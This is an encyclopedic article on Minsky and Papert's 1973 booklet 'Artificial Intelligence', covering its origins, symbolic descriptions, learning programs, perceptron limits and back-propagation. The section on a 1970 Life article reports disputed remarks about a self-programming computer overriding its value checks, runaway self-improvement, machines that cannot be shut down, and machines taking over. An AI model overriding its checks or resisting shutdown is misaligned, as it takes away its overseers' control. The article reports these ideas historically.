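# Minsky and Papert's Condon Lectures booklet "Artificial Intelligence" (1973)

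## The Oregon lectures, the booklet and the laboratory's other statements

"Artificial Intelligence" is a booklet by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Oregon State System of Higher Education published it in 1973 in the Condon Lectures, a series on science for non-specialists. In it, Minsky and Papert explain how they thought a machine could come to see, learn and use common sense, and why they expected little from some of the methods then popular. According to Minsky, the text is that of Memo 252, the progress report their laboratory had issued in January 1972.

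Minsky (1927–2016) helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI). Papert (1928–2016), a mathematician born in South Africa, had studied children's thinking with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva before he came to MIT. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what one simple kind of learning machine cannot do. The AI group they led dated from 1958 and for some years belonged to Project MAC, MIT's large computing laboratory. In December 1970 it became a separate laboratory with Minsky and Papert as co-directors (Licklider and Fredkin, 1971, *Project MAC Progress Report VIII*). Its members wrote programs that picked out toy blocks in a camera picture, others that steered a mechanical hand to stack them, and others that answered questions in English. They also worked on new ways of teaching children. Most of the money came from the US Department of Defense's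 Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The National Science Foundation paid for the studies of education and child development, and Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, also mention smaller sums from NASA and the National Institutes of Health.

Two terms appear in nearly everything the laboratory wrote. A heuristic program solves problems with rules of thumb, which usually help but are not guaranteed to work. To find the volume of an odd shape, for example, it might first try cutting the shape into familiar pieces. A symbolic description is a data structure that uses explicit symbols to represent the parts of a thing and the relations between them, such as a square, a circle and the relation "below". In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the text that Minsky later put on the web, Minsky and Papert (1971)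 call such a description a model of the thing, not just a name for it. Some features are explicit in the model, some are implicit, and some are missing.

### The lecture in Portland, February 1970

The Oregon State Board of Higher Education founded the Condon Lectures in 1944 in honour of Thomas Condon, a missionary who became Oregon's first professor of geology and gave free public talks near his cottage on the coast. Three universities, in Corvallis, Portland and Eugene, hosted the lectures every year. According to the University of Oregon Libraries' *Condon Lectures Series records*, their purpose was "to interpret significant scientific research to the nonspecialist". Robert Oppenheimer and Carl Sagan spoke in the series. Oregon State University's *History of the Condon Lectures at Oregon State* lists Minsky as a speaker but not Papert.

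A tape survives of one of Minsky's talks, *Mechanisms and image* (Minsky, 1970), given on 25 February 1970. The dean of science at Portland State University introduced Minsky, who spoke for an hour and forty minutes about recent work on computer vision.

It is fairly clear what he had to report at that moment, because the laboratory was then writing up its previous year's work. The *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) covers some work up to that February and is mostly about vision. Minsky and Papert wrote that nearly all earlier researchers had followed one plan, in which a program cleans up the picture, sharpens its features, extracts edges and corners, groups these into objects and finally identifies the objects. They argued that each stage passes its mistakes to the next, and after several stages the result is chaos. They wanted later stages to be able to query earlier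 ones. Their colleague Arnold Griffith had a program that worked along these lines. It first found some of the edges in a scene of blocks, then proposed where others might be, for instance parallel to a known edge or where a region needed completing, and then checked the picture for them. Such a method needs to propose only tens of lines rather than thousands, and checking for a line at a known place takes far less computation than searching for every line everywhere.

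In early 1970 they called this a "vertical" system. By the end of the year they had borrowed a better word, heterarchy, from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. A heterarchy is an organisation of programs in which procedures can call on one another, so that none is simply a part of another.

### *Life* magazine, November 1970

Nine months after the Portland lecture, Minsky reached a much larger public through *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach's article for *Life*. The article described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and quoted Minsky as expecting, "in from three to eight years", a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon after that have incalculable powers. Other researchers told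 Darrach that this timetable was somewhat wishful, and a common reply was "Give us 15 years".

Darrach gave almost as much space to fears about intelligent machines. People might build a computer to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but if it could write its own programs, it could write one that overrode the test, even without malice. The researchers at Project MAC also foresaw computers designing more intelligent computers, which would design better ones in turn, and Minsky was afraid that this spiral "could get out of control". He thought people could not simply switch off a system that ran a country's defence or economy, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and the Soviet Union, which he put only three years behind, would have the United States at its mercy. According to Darrach, Minsky and Papert both believed that people had to solve the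 problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything society's survival depended on. Otherwise the machines might take over for good, and then, Minsky said, "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

It is unclear how much of this Minsky said. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, collected the evidence against the article. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, says Minsky "vehemently denied" the sentence about three to eight years, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project, complained that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, called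 Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the moon when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

That is a poor record, and the famous forecast should not count as Minsky's considered view. His later account of that view also calls for some caution. In the 1997 interview he said he had sided with his colleague John McCarthy, who gave the field anything from four to four hundred years, but the earliest trace Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that remark dates from 1981. Minsky's published forecasts from before 1970 were optimistic. In 1961 he thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he was convinced that the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Those forecasts allow several times as long as the one in *Life*. Experts in general expected it to take longer still.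 In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27% expected machines of adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

The remarks about control come from the same reporter and deserve some of the same doubt, although none of the denials that Muehlhauser gathered is specifically about them. The laboratory's papers support one detail of the article. Darrach wrote that Minsky and Papert had begun that autumn to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and quoted Papert on the page of instructions needed to tell it that when Mary had a little lamb "she didn't have it for lunch". A project on children's stories appears in the laboratory's papers a month later.

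### Two proposals to ARPA, 1970 and 1971

Those papers were a funding application dated December 1970, Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*. It promised systems with practical uses in three fields: machines that handle objects under the guidance of a camera, programs that understand written English, and advanced applied mathematics. Its tone is very different from that of *Life*. Minsky and Papert told the agency that AI already did well by human standards on puzzles and games, but that once a task called for some understanding of space, time or people's desires, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". They printed a long conversation about toy blocks between a person and a new program by their student Terry Winograd, and warned twice that the program would do much worse if the person changed the subject.

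Minsky and Papert set no date for a machine of human intelligence, but they were convinced that a powerful intelligence could find its way in the real world with the equivalent of "less than a million statements". Collecting these would take many man-years, as compiling an encyclopedia does, and nobody could reasonably begin until there were convincing prototypes to choose from. According to Darrach, Minsky said that he had warned the Pentagon "again and again" about dangerous country ahead. The account of aims and strategy that he and Papert sent to the Pentagon's research agency the next month contains no such warning, though he may have given it orally.

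Parts of this proposal reappear in Memo 252 and so, if Minsky is right about the text, in the booklet. They include the complaint that AI was going through a "crisis of identity", the contrast between seeking more computing power and organising knowledge better, and the case for micro-worlds, deliberately simplified models of one kind of situation. The memo's wording is milder. In 1970 Minsky and Papert called the work on perceptrons (the learning machines of their 1969 book) "a serious deflection", suspected that research on automatic theorem-proving was becoming another, and added that they were not encouraging their students to pursue it. The corresponding passage in the memo keeps only the suspicion. The memo's discussion of how much a machine would have to know also omits the million statements.

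In their next proposal, in October 1971, Minsky and Papert reported that their machine had looked at a pile of blocks that partly hid one another, taken the pile apart and rebuilt it in mirror image. They admitted that the vision system hardly used its means for free exchange between its parts, and ran "as if it were a series of separate heterarchical programs". Their goals for 1972 were accordingly modest. The vision group would learn to use shadows, which had been a problem, as evidence, and the language group would try to connect one micro-world with another, which nobody had yet done. Minsky and Papert also told ARPA, their funder, that their forthcoming progress report had "taken the form of a monograph" on the fundamental problems of AI. So the essay that Oregon later printed was first written for ARPA.

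### The progress report of January 1972

Memo 252, Minsky and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972), is dated 1 January 1972 and runs to 137 pages. Its abstract describes it as an attempt to combine a technical report with "an exposition of our point of view". The same text fills pages 129 to 224 of Project MAC's annual report. It is surprisingly accessible to lay readers for a laboratory report, since it opens with a puzzle from an intelligence test and a five-year-old's drawing of a cube. It also reflects the laboratory's approach to scholarship. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the Early MIT Artificial Intelligence Memos*, Minsky recalled that the laboratory's early strategy was "to be unscholarly". By his account, he and his colleagues assumed that whatever they did was probably new, and saw little need to review the literature or double-check.

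Most people who read the text today read the version on Minsky's web page, which is dated 11 December 1971. Minsky says there that he corrected "a few misprints and awkward expressions", but he did slightly more than that. In the memo of January 1972, Minsky and Papert sum up their position as a thesis about the mind: "Thinking is based on the use of SYMBOLIC DESCRIPTIONS". On the web page, Minsky changed this to a plan of research, writing that their viewpoint was "to study the use of symbolic descriptions". He also removed the hope that their work on education would grow into a centre like Piaget's in Geneva.

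He also left out the end, a detailed discussion of Winograd's dissertation, and referred readers to the dissertation instead. The web version includes only the first few sections of the final chapter, on knowledge and generality, which begins on page 186 of the Project MAC volume and so takes up well over a third of it.

### The booklet and a third proposal, 1973

Minsky is also the main source for the report's later publication. He writes on his web page that it "was later published as a book" in the Condon Lectures. He gives the year as 1974 and the publisher as the University of Oregon Press, while the usual citation gives 1973 and the Oregon State System of Higher Education. The University of Oregon's archive of the series stops at 1971, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy. There seems to be no copy of the booklet online to compare with the memo, so the claim that the two texts are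 the same depends on Minsky's statement.

If he is right, the booklet is certainly not a transcript of the Portland lecture. It covers work that was unfinished in February 1970, especially Winograd's dissertation, which MIT issued a year later, and it has a second author whom the record of the lecture does not mention. Most likely, Minsky owed the series a written text, as its lecturers often did, and he and Papert submitted the best general statement they already had.

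Minsky and Papert (1973) again asked ARPA for money that June, in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, and this time they gave a time frame. They conceded that their earlier proposals had not given a very clear picture of the actual projects, and listed milestones instead. In the main one, a person would tell the computer in ordinary English that a circuit board probably had a faulty diode, perhaps the third in the row on the left, and the computer would find the diode by sight, check it and replace it, without a diagram of the board or special marks on it. Another milestone was a machine that could make a cup of instant coffee. They declined to date each item but "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years", although they described some as much more difficult than the diode repair.

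Minsky and Papert also asked how many such problems lay between them and real intelligence. They believed the number of subsystems was large, but smaller than in an Apollo mission to the moon, and said the laboratory had already considered "a significant fraction" of the topics. This was their boldest claim to their funder in these years, though they gave no date for completing the whole.

In the Oregon booklet's opening and its discussions of learning from examples and general knowledge, Minsky and Papert give no date for a machine with human abilities and say nothing about losing control of one. Their closest remark to a forecast is about common sense. They write that once a system has gathered enough knowledge, it will no doubt understand many new problems with only a few additional facts, but "we have no right to expect this" before it knows as much about the world as a child learns during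 the elementary school years.

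## Symbolic descriptions as the basis of seeing and learning

Minsky and Papert argue that seeing, reasoning by analogy and learning are the same kind of activity, in which a person or program builds, compares and changes symbolic descriptions. If that is right, many problems that seem to need intuition become ordinary computing problems, because a program can work on the descriptions instead of the things themselves. Their test for any theory of vision is that one "should be able to use it to make a Seeing Machine".

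The symbols that stand for a thing's parts and their relations need not be words. A description can also mark some features as essential and others as ornamental, and Minsky and Papert thought the most useful descriptions would resemble computer programs. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of the laboratory, quoted their definition from page 11 of the printed booklet. The quotation has the same wording as Memo 252, which gives some independent support to Minsky's statement that the booklet and the memo match.

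### Seeing without fixed stages

Minsky and Papert use an example from the psychologist Fred Attneave that has two rows of four identical shapes. Most people see diamonds in one row and squares in the other. Minsky and Papert's explanation is that people describe the row first, then use its direction as the axis for describing each shape in it. Along one axis the shape consists of two triangles and has a point on each side, while along the other it consists of two rectangles and has a flat bottom. They say that most three-year-olds do not believe the diamond and the square are the same shape.

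This was part of a wider attack on the usual picture of the mind, which Minsky and Papert called the "layer-cake scheme", in which information passes from the world through sensation, perception and recognition to cognition. They accepted it for the outermost nerves, which mostly carry signals one way, but thought it failed further in, where knowledge and purposes affect what a person sees. For example, the same badly printed letter can be an H in one word and an A in another, so a reader can't identify it from its shape alone and has to know the language.

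Minsky and Papert's alternative was heterarchy, in which procedures call on one another. The parts of a rocket, by contrast, form a hierarchy, in which a bearing belongs to a pump and the pump to an engine. They admitted that the theory of heterarchical systems, and even practical rules for building them, were still in their infancy.

Adolfo Guzman's SEE (1968) shows how much a program could do without heterarchy. It takes a line drawing of blocks and uses the shapes of the corners to work out which regions belong to the same block. An arrow-shaped corner usually marks the outside edge of one object, so the program links the two regions on either side of the arrow's shaft. A fork usually shows three faces of one object, so it links all three. A T usually appears where one object's edge disappears behind another object, so the program treats it as evidence against a link. In one scene, these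 rules correctly sorted thirteen regions into four blocks.

SEE also merged some regions that people would keep apart, and it used no knowledge of common shapes. If another program rejected SEE's first answer, SEE could not offer a second, though heterarchy was supposed to make that possible. Dreyfus added that rules about where straight lines meet are no use for curved objects. This seriously limits SEE as a model of vision, but other descriptions might be able to handle curves.

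### A is to B as C is to which?

Minsky and Papert introduce their theory with a puzzle from an intelligence test. In figure A, a big circle surrounds the upper of two smaller figures, and in figure B it surrounds the lower one. Figure C has a big triangle, and the task is to choose the drawing that relates to C as B relates to A. A child who answers correctly usually says that the big circle moves down in the first pair and the big triangle moves down in the second.

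Those are two different rules, since one is about a circle and the other about a triangle. They become the same rule if the child says "the big figure" both times. The difficulty therefore lies in finding suitable descriptions, and Minsky and Papert propose a procedure for it:

1. Describe A, and describe C.
2. Change the description of A until it describes B.
3. Describe that change.
4. Make the same change to the description of C. If the result fits one of the answers much better than the rest, choose that answer. Otherwise start again with different descriptions.

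The earlier steps describe pictures, such as "a square below a circle". The third step, which is the important one, describes a change in a description: whatever surrounded the upper figure now surrounds the lower one. Because this description of the change doesn't mention the circle, it can also apply to the triangle. Minsky and Papert held that even simple vision problems require both kinds of description.

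Thomas Evans had written a program on this plan in 1964, described in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*. In one of his examples, figure A has a dot above a triangle that has a small rectangle inside it. In figure B the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. The first half of the program divides each figure into objects and calculates the relations between them from a list Evans supplied, such as "inside", "above" and "left of". The second half finds rules that turn A into B, loosens each one just enough that it also turns C into one of the answers, and picks the strongest resulting rule. Figure C has a dot above a closed shape with a Z inside it, so the matching answer has the Z to the left of that shape and no dot.

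According to Minsky and Papert, the program did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests of this kind, which surprised people who thought such a simple theory could not come near human performance. They acknowledged that it could handle only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience. The program also did not extract lines and curves from the drawings itself, which matters for a theory of seeing. Evans entered them by hand as lists of coordinates, though he thought a fairly simple line-tracing program could do this job.

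### Learning what an arch is

Patrick Winston, a doctoral student of Minsky's, wrote a program that, unlike Evans's, learned. He presented it in his 1970 thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. The program uses SEE to separate the blocks in a scene, then represents the scene as a network of objects and relations. Some relations, including contact and support, are built in. To teach it the word "arch", the experimenter shows it four scenes and tells it which are arches.

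| Scene | Experimenter's label | Change to the stored description |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks support a third | Arch | The program stores the whole network as "arch" |
| The same, but the uprights touch | Not an arch | The uprights must not touch |
| The uprights do not support the top block | Not an arch | The uprights must support the top block |
| The top block is a wedge instead of a brick | Arch | The top block can be any prism |

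The second scene shows why counterexamples are useful. Before the experimenter labels the scene, the program compares it with the descriptions in its memory and provisionally identifies it as an arch, the closest match. From the correction, the program learns that the gap between the uprights is essential, where before it was just one fact about the first scene.

The fourth scene requires the program to generalise. It looks in memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism". It could have invented a class called "brick or wedge", but that would hardly generalise at all. If the experimenter then showed it an arch with a pyramid on top, it would have to widen the class again, to "object".

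Once Winston's program has learned "arch", it can use the concept to describe other scenes. Before learning it, the program would have described a scene of nine blocks as a huge and almost useless network of relations, but now it can describe groups of those blocks as arches. This is the best evidence in the booklet that learning and seeing can share one mechanism. Minsky and Papert believe that a set of adjusted numbers could not be reused in this way. The program can also solve analogy puzzles, because its comparison of two scenes is itself a description in the same format. It can therefore compare the difference between A and B with the difference between C and each possible answer.

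The program learned "column" in a similar way, from six scenes. The first was a column of three blocks. From the next four, the program learned that the blocks must be neatly aligned, that they can be wedges as well as bricks, that each must support the next, and that they must form a group. The sixth scene was a column of four blocks. The smallest class in memory that contained both "three" and "four" was "integer", so the program concluded that a column could have any number of blocks. In practice this meant three or more, because its grouping procedure did not treat two blocks as a group.

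Minsky and Papert asked whether this generalisation was too rash, and answered that it depended on what other knowledge the program had. With a concept of "small integer", the program would have generalised more cautiously, and a supervising program could attach a warning to conclusions drawn from little evidence. This answer is fair, but it means that the generalisation came as much from the list of classes in memory as from the columns.

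Minsky and Papert used the same idea to defend Richard Greenblatt's chess program, which disappointed visitors to the laboratory because it remembered nothing from one game to the next. They cared more about how a program decided what to record than about how long it kept the record, and they argued that this program did an important kind of learning within each game, when it built and used summaries of the positions it was analysing. Exact positions seldom recur, so there was no point in keeping the summaries until someone found descriptions that covered broader classes of positions.

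### Eggs and egg-cups

Minsky and Papert also applied the theory to children, using a well-known experiment of Piaget's. An adult shows a child some eggs and the same number of egg-cups, and the child agrees that the numbers are equal. The adult then spreads the eggs out. A typical five-year-old now says that there are more eggs, while a typical seven-year-old says "Of course not!"

Minsky and Papert argued that the five-year-old can reason well enough but chooses the wrong description, taking "more" to mean "reaches further". They rejected the usual explanation, that the younger child is carried away by appearances and cannot yet reason about the things themselves. "Reaches further" is usually a good rule. Children stand back to back to see who is bigger, and they share out a drink by comparing the levels in two identical glasses. Minsky and Papert cited a similar experiment with water,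 in which some children said that the thinner of two containers held more, as evidence that children choose the rule and that no law of perception forces it on them.

Minsky and Papert then set out the older child's reasoning much like the trace of a running program. The spread-out eggs reach further, which suggests more eggs, but they are also sparser, which suggests fewer. These rules conflict, so the child drops them and tries counting, but there are too many eggs to count. Next the child considers what has happened to the eggs. Nobody added or removed any, and anyone could push them back together. Both facts imply that the number of eggs is the same, so the child accepts that answer. On this account, the older child has learned to sort descriptions into kinds, such as spatial and numerical, and to know which kind to trust.

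This explanation is more precise than "carried away by appearances", and the water experiment counts against the idea that every child must judge by a fixed law of perception, but the experiment does not show that children go through these steps. Minsky and Papert described no program that carried them out, so the theory had not passed the kind of test they set for theories of vision. They admitted that the success of Evans's program did not strictly prove anything about how people think, and that it would be hard to design a direct experiment to settle whether brains use symbolic descriptions. They claimed that programs like Evans's were the only models of this kind of thinking that worked well enough to deserve serious study.

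### Who chooses the features

Minsky and Papert acknowledged that their learning programs started with "very substantial initial structures" and many built-in "innate ideas". Winston's program, for instance, needs priorities that make support and contact count for more than colour. What it learns also depends on the teacher, because examples given in the wrong order can lead it so far astray that it has to go back or start again. Minsky and Papert thought this no worse than ordinary teaching, which also sometimes fails when the teacher does not know what is going on in a pupil's mind.

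Dreyfus was much more critical of Winston's program. In his introduction to the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that it doesn't show how a machine could learn what is relevant, because the programmer "selects and preweights the primitives". Any group of objects has indefinitely many relationships in common. Two blocks might have the same owner, price and distance from the door, none of which has anything to do with arches. Dreyfus thought the first stage of learning, which Winston's program skips, is picking out the few features that matter through repeated experience.

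Dreyfus also objected that the definition leaves out what arches are for, such as walking through, or holding up a weight while leaving a useful space underneath. Winston had acknowledged this and saw no obstacle in principle to adding such functions to the program's descriptions. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write down what people know about walking simply from having a body. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later generalized the point in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argued that anyone who divides an everyday situation into elements does so for some purpose, and that the choice of elements already reflects that purpose.

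Dreyfus also made a weaker argument, citing experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch which suggested that people classify things by how close they are to a typical example, without using a list of necessary conditions. This is evidence against the finished definition of an arch as an account of the human concept, but weaker evidence against descriptions in general, because Winston's program also identifies a new scene by finding the most similar description in its memory. Dreyfus conceded that people might follow rules unconsciously.

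Minsky and Papert had already considered the choice of features and did not think it was a serious problem. They invited readers to list plausible ways of describing the change from A to B, and predicted that few would get far beyond phrases like "inside of", "left of" and "bigger than". This is convincing for an intelligence test, where the person who drew the puzzle has already left out nearly everything irrelevant, but much less so for a street or a kitchen. Elsewhere they came closer to Dreyfus's view, writing that a different activity might need different priorities, and that a child or machine would have to acquire and organise its basic descriptive concepts before it could learn much about mechanical structures.

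So both sides recognised that Winston's program needed something in place before it could learn. Dreyfus was right that the program does not explain this starting point, since it can combine its basic relations into new concepts but cannot discover a basic relation that Winston left out. This does not rule out a program that could. Any learner has to start with some structure, and Minsky and Papert admitted that they were in a poor position to say how much a machine would need to develop as fast as a child. They thought this structure might even be much simpler than the programs they already had.

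## The case against learning by adjusting numbers

Winston's program learned by changing a description, while most learning programs of the time changed numbers. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, improved its play by adjusting numerical parameters. Minsky and Papert agreed that it played well, but they did not think this kind of learning could lead to general intelligence. They had proved theorems about what the simplest such machines cannot compute. They also argued more broadly, though they could not prove it, that numbers are the wrong form for storing what a machine has learned.

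### A ladder of decision rules

The simplest of these machines decide by adding up evidence. Each input is 1 (yes) or 0 (no) and has a weight, a number for how much it counts. The machine answers yes if the weighted total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert placed this rule in a hierarchy of increasingly complex ones. They hoped such a hierarchy would replace the old question of whether a whole is more than the sum of its parts, which they found too vague to answer.

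| Rule | When the machine answers yes |
|---|---|
| Extremely atomic | One particular input is yes; the others have no effect |
| Veto | Every input is yes |
| Majority | At least M of the N inputs are yes |
| Linear threshold | The weights of the yes inputs add up to more than the threshold |
| Equivalent pair | The inputs come in pairs, and the two members of every pair match |
| Symmetrical | The pattern of inputs is symmetrical about a centre or a line |
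| Perceptron | A linear threshold rule says yes when applied to some very simple functions of the inputs |
| Gamba perceptron | A linear threshold rule says yes when applied to the outputs of other linear threshold rules |

One of the two exercises Minsky and Papert left to the reader is to show that the first three rules are special cases of the linear threshold. If every input has a weight of 1, a threshold of N − ½ gives the veto rule and M − ½ gives the majority rule. The rule that copies a single input gives that input a weight of 1 and the others 0, with a threshold of ½.

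The other exercise is to show that the equivalent-pair rule is not a special case. A single pair is enough. Call the inputs x and y, their weights w1 and w2, and the threshold t. The machine must answer yes when x and y are the same and no when they differ, which puts four conditions on the numbers:

- Both inputs are 0, so the answer must be yes: 0 > t.
- Both inputs are 1, so the answer must be yes: w1 + w2 > t.
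- Only x is 1, so the answer must be no: w1 ≤ t.
- Only y is 1, so the answer must be no: w2 ≤ t.

Adding the last two conditions gives w1 + w2 ≤ 2t. Since t is negative, 2t is less than t, so w1 + w2 is also less than t, which contradicts the second condition. No suitable weights exist, so no amount of training can find them. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises when all the other inputs are 0.

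A perceptron avoids this problem by first computing simple functions of the inputs. A separate function can check each pair for a match, and the weighted sum then checks that every pair matches. But the designer has to supply those functions, and training adjusts only the weights in the sum.

The Gamba perceptron, named after the Italian physicist Augusto Gamba, uses weighted sums in both layers. Two first-layer units are enough for one pair. Unit a fires if x + y > 0.5, and unit b fires if x + y > 1.5. The machine answers yes if b − a > −0.5.

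| x | y | a | b | b − a | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

With several pairs, the machine can sum b − a over all of them and keep the same threshold, because each matching pair adds 0 and each mismatch adds −1.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, worked out which properties of a picture a perceptron can detect. The question is trivial without some limit on the simple functions in the perceptron's weighted sum, because a single function could detect the property by itself. So they limited either the number of points each function could depend on or the distance between those points.

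Some properties, such as convexity, are easy for a perceptron to detect. A figure fails to be convex only if two of its points have a point between them that lies outside the figure, so functions that each look at three points are enough. Detecting whether a figure is all in one piece is much harder. Suppose each function sees only a small region, and take a long figure that is in two pieces. A change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a different change at the right end, but both changes together would leave the figure in two pieces again. To answer correctly, the perceptron's total must rise above the threshold after either change alone. Since no function sees both ends, making both changes raises the total by both amounts, and the perceptron wrongly answers that the figure is connected. Two changes that move the total in the same direction cannot cancel out when made together,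 which is also why a single weighted sum fails on the pair exercise.

Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for functions that look at a limited number of points anywhere in the picture. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron that detects connectedness needs functions that each look at many hundreds of points.

They were also unimpressed by the theorem that had made perceptrons attractive. It guarantees that a simple training procedure will eventually find correct weights if any exist, but trying every possible setting would too, so speed is what matters. In some cases, training time grew faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. In others, storing the weights took more room than storing every figure the machine was supposed to recognise.

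Minsky and Papert thought adjusting weights could work well when someone had chosen the simple functions to suit the task, as in Samuel's program. They did not object to machine learning as such, but held that significant learning at a significant rate "presupposes some significant prior structure".

### Terminal learning

The theorems are about machines with one layer of adjustable weights. The booklet's broader argument would apply to any system that stores its experience as numbers.

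Minsky and Papert argued that training leaves only a set of numerical values. How much each weight matters depends on all the others, so no weight has a meaning of its own. They also argued that higher-level processes can use the results of experience only in a form with "at least some of the characteristics of computer programs", such as a fragment of a program or a description of how to change one. If both premises are true, no other part of the system can build on the learned numbers. The system can refine the hypotheses its designers gave it, but it cannot learn to learn better. They called this terminal learning, and thought it was often useful at the last stage of an application but potentially crippling in a system meant to develop further.

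Minsky and Papert give an example from chess, in which a program finds that an opposing knight could move to a square where it would attack the program's queen and rook at once. A conventional program passes back only a number, which lowers the rating of the move that led there. Minsky and Papert wanted it to pass back a description of the threat, so that the part that proposes moves could look for a way to defend the square, counterattack, or move one of the threatened pieces. Chess programs turned out not to need such descriptions, though this is a plausible account of how people play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a search that passed back numerical scores.

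Minsky and Papert thought numerical theories of learning were popular partly because people misunderstand practice. They proposed that each useful attempt by a tennis player changes the player's program, much as a programmer fixes one bug after another. Observers cannot see these separate changes, so the improvement looks gradual, as if each of thousands of strokes strengthened some connection a little. A child takes perhaps fifteen minutes to learn to walk on stilts, they wrote, but only five if someone says to keep pulling them up. They gave no data for this, and admitted that their view was extreme and that some physical skills probably do need repetition. They were more interested in how a child can often learn a word from a single explanation.

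The argument's first premise is true of individual weights, but the second is much more doubtful. One part of a machine might be able to use numbers from another part even if no person could say what those numbers meant. Testing this required training a machine with several layers, and in 1973 there was no established way to do that.

### Two guesses about layered machines

Researchers in numerical learning knew about its limits, and many hoped to overcome them by adding layers. Minsky and Papert doubted this would work. They wrote that almost nothing was known about what the Gamba perceptron, a layered machine, could compute, but they believed "it can do little more than can a low order perceptron", meaning one in which each function depends on only a few points. They thought it might recognise some relations between points, but hardly any relations between those relations.

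This belief cannot be right as a claim about what is possible in principle. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams credit Minsky and Papert themselves with pointing out that a large enough first layer can always recode the inputs so that the output unit gives the required answers. The layer might need an enormous number of units, though, so the belief could still be true of machines of a practical size.

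The parity problem shows that it is not true in general. The task is to answer yes if an odd number of inputs are 1. Minsky and Papert had proved in *Perceptrons* that a perceptron can do this only if at least one of its functions depends on every input, so no low-order perceptron can do it once there are more than a few inputs. A Gamba perceptron needs only one first-layer unit for each input. The first unit fires if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit weights these units +1, −1, +1 and so on, so the total is 1 for an odd number of inputs that are 1 and 0 for an even number.

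Minsky and Papert's other guess was about training. A theorem guarantees that training succeeds for machines with one layer, but nobody had found a good equivalent for machines with several. They suspected that the difficulty was fundamental, and that no algorithm could find solutions for multilayer machines "by successive local approximations", that is, by making one small improvement after another. They admitted that they did not know how to prove anything about this, or even how "to formulate it in a respectably technical manner".

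### Back-propagation

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a method of this kind. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants, and Paul Werbos had proposed much the same idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

The difficulty lies in the hidden units, the ones between input and output. The examples specify what the output units should do, but not what any hidden unit should do, so it isn't obvious which weights to blame for a mistake. Back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributes:

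1. Start with small random weights. If all the weights were equal, the hidden units would all receive the same corrections and never come to do different jobs.
2. Present an input and work upwards through the layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total into an output between 0 and 1, using a smooth S-shaped curve.
3. Compare the outputs with the desired ones. The error is half the sum of the squared differences.
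4. For each output unit, subtract the desired output from the actual one and multiply by the slope of the curve at that point. The result, the unit's error signal, measures how the error would change if the unit's total input rose slightly.
5. Work back down. For each hidden unit, take the error signals of the units it feeds, multiply each by the connecting weight, add them up, and multiply by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve.
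6. For each connection, multiply the error signal of the unit above by the output of the unit below. This gives the effect of that weight on the error. Move the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

Suppose an output unit produces 0.8 when it should produce 1. The difference is −0.2 and the slope of the usual curve at that point is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error signal is −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. If a hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds the output unit through a weight of 2, that weight's effect on the error is −0.032 × 0.5 = −0.016. Because this is negative, a larger weight would reduce the error, so the procedure raises the weight. The hidden unit's slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its own error signal is −0.032 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.016, which the procedure uses to correct the weights below.

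This requires units whose response is both smooth and curved. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. A straight-line response would have a usable slope, but extra layers would then add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

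In 1985, Rumelhart and colleagues reported training networks hundreds of times to tell whether two inputs differ, with only two failures. This is the pair exercise with the answers reversed. The method also solved parity problems with up to eight inputs, using hidden units that counted the inputs much as described above. In 1986, they trained a network on symmetry, another rule from the booklet's ladder. The network had six inputs and needed only two hidden units. Within each hidden unit, mirror-image inputs had equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled out and left both units off. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no other pattern could cancel out.

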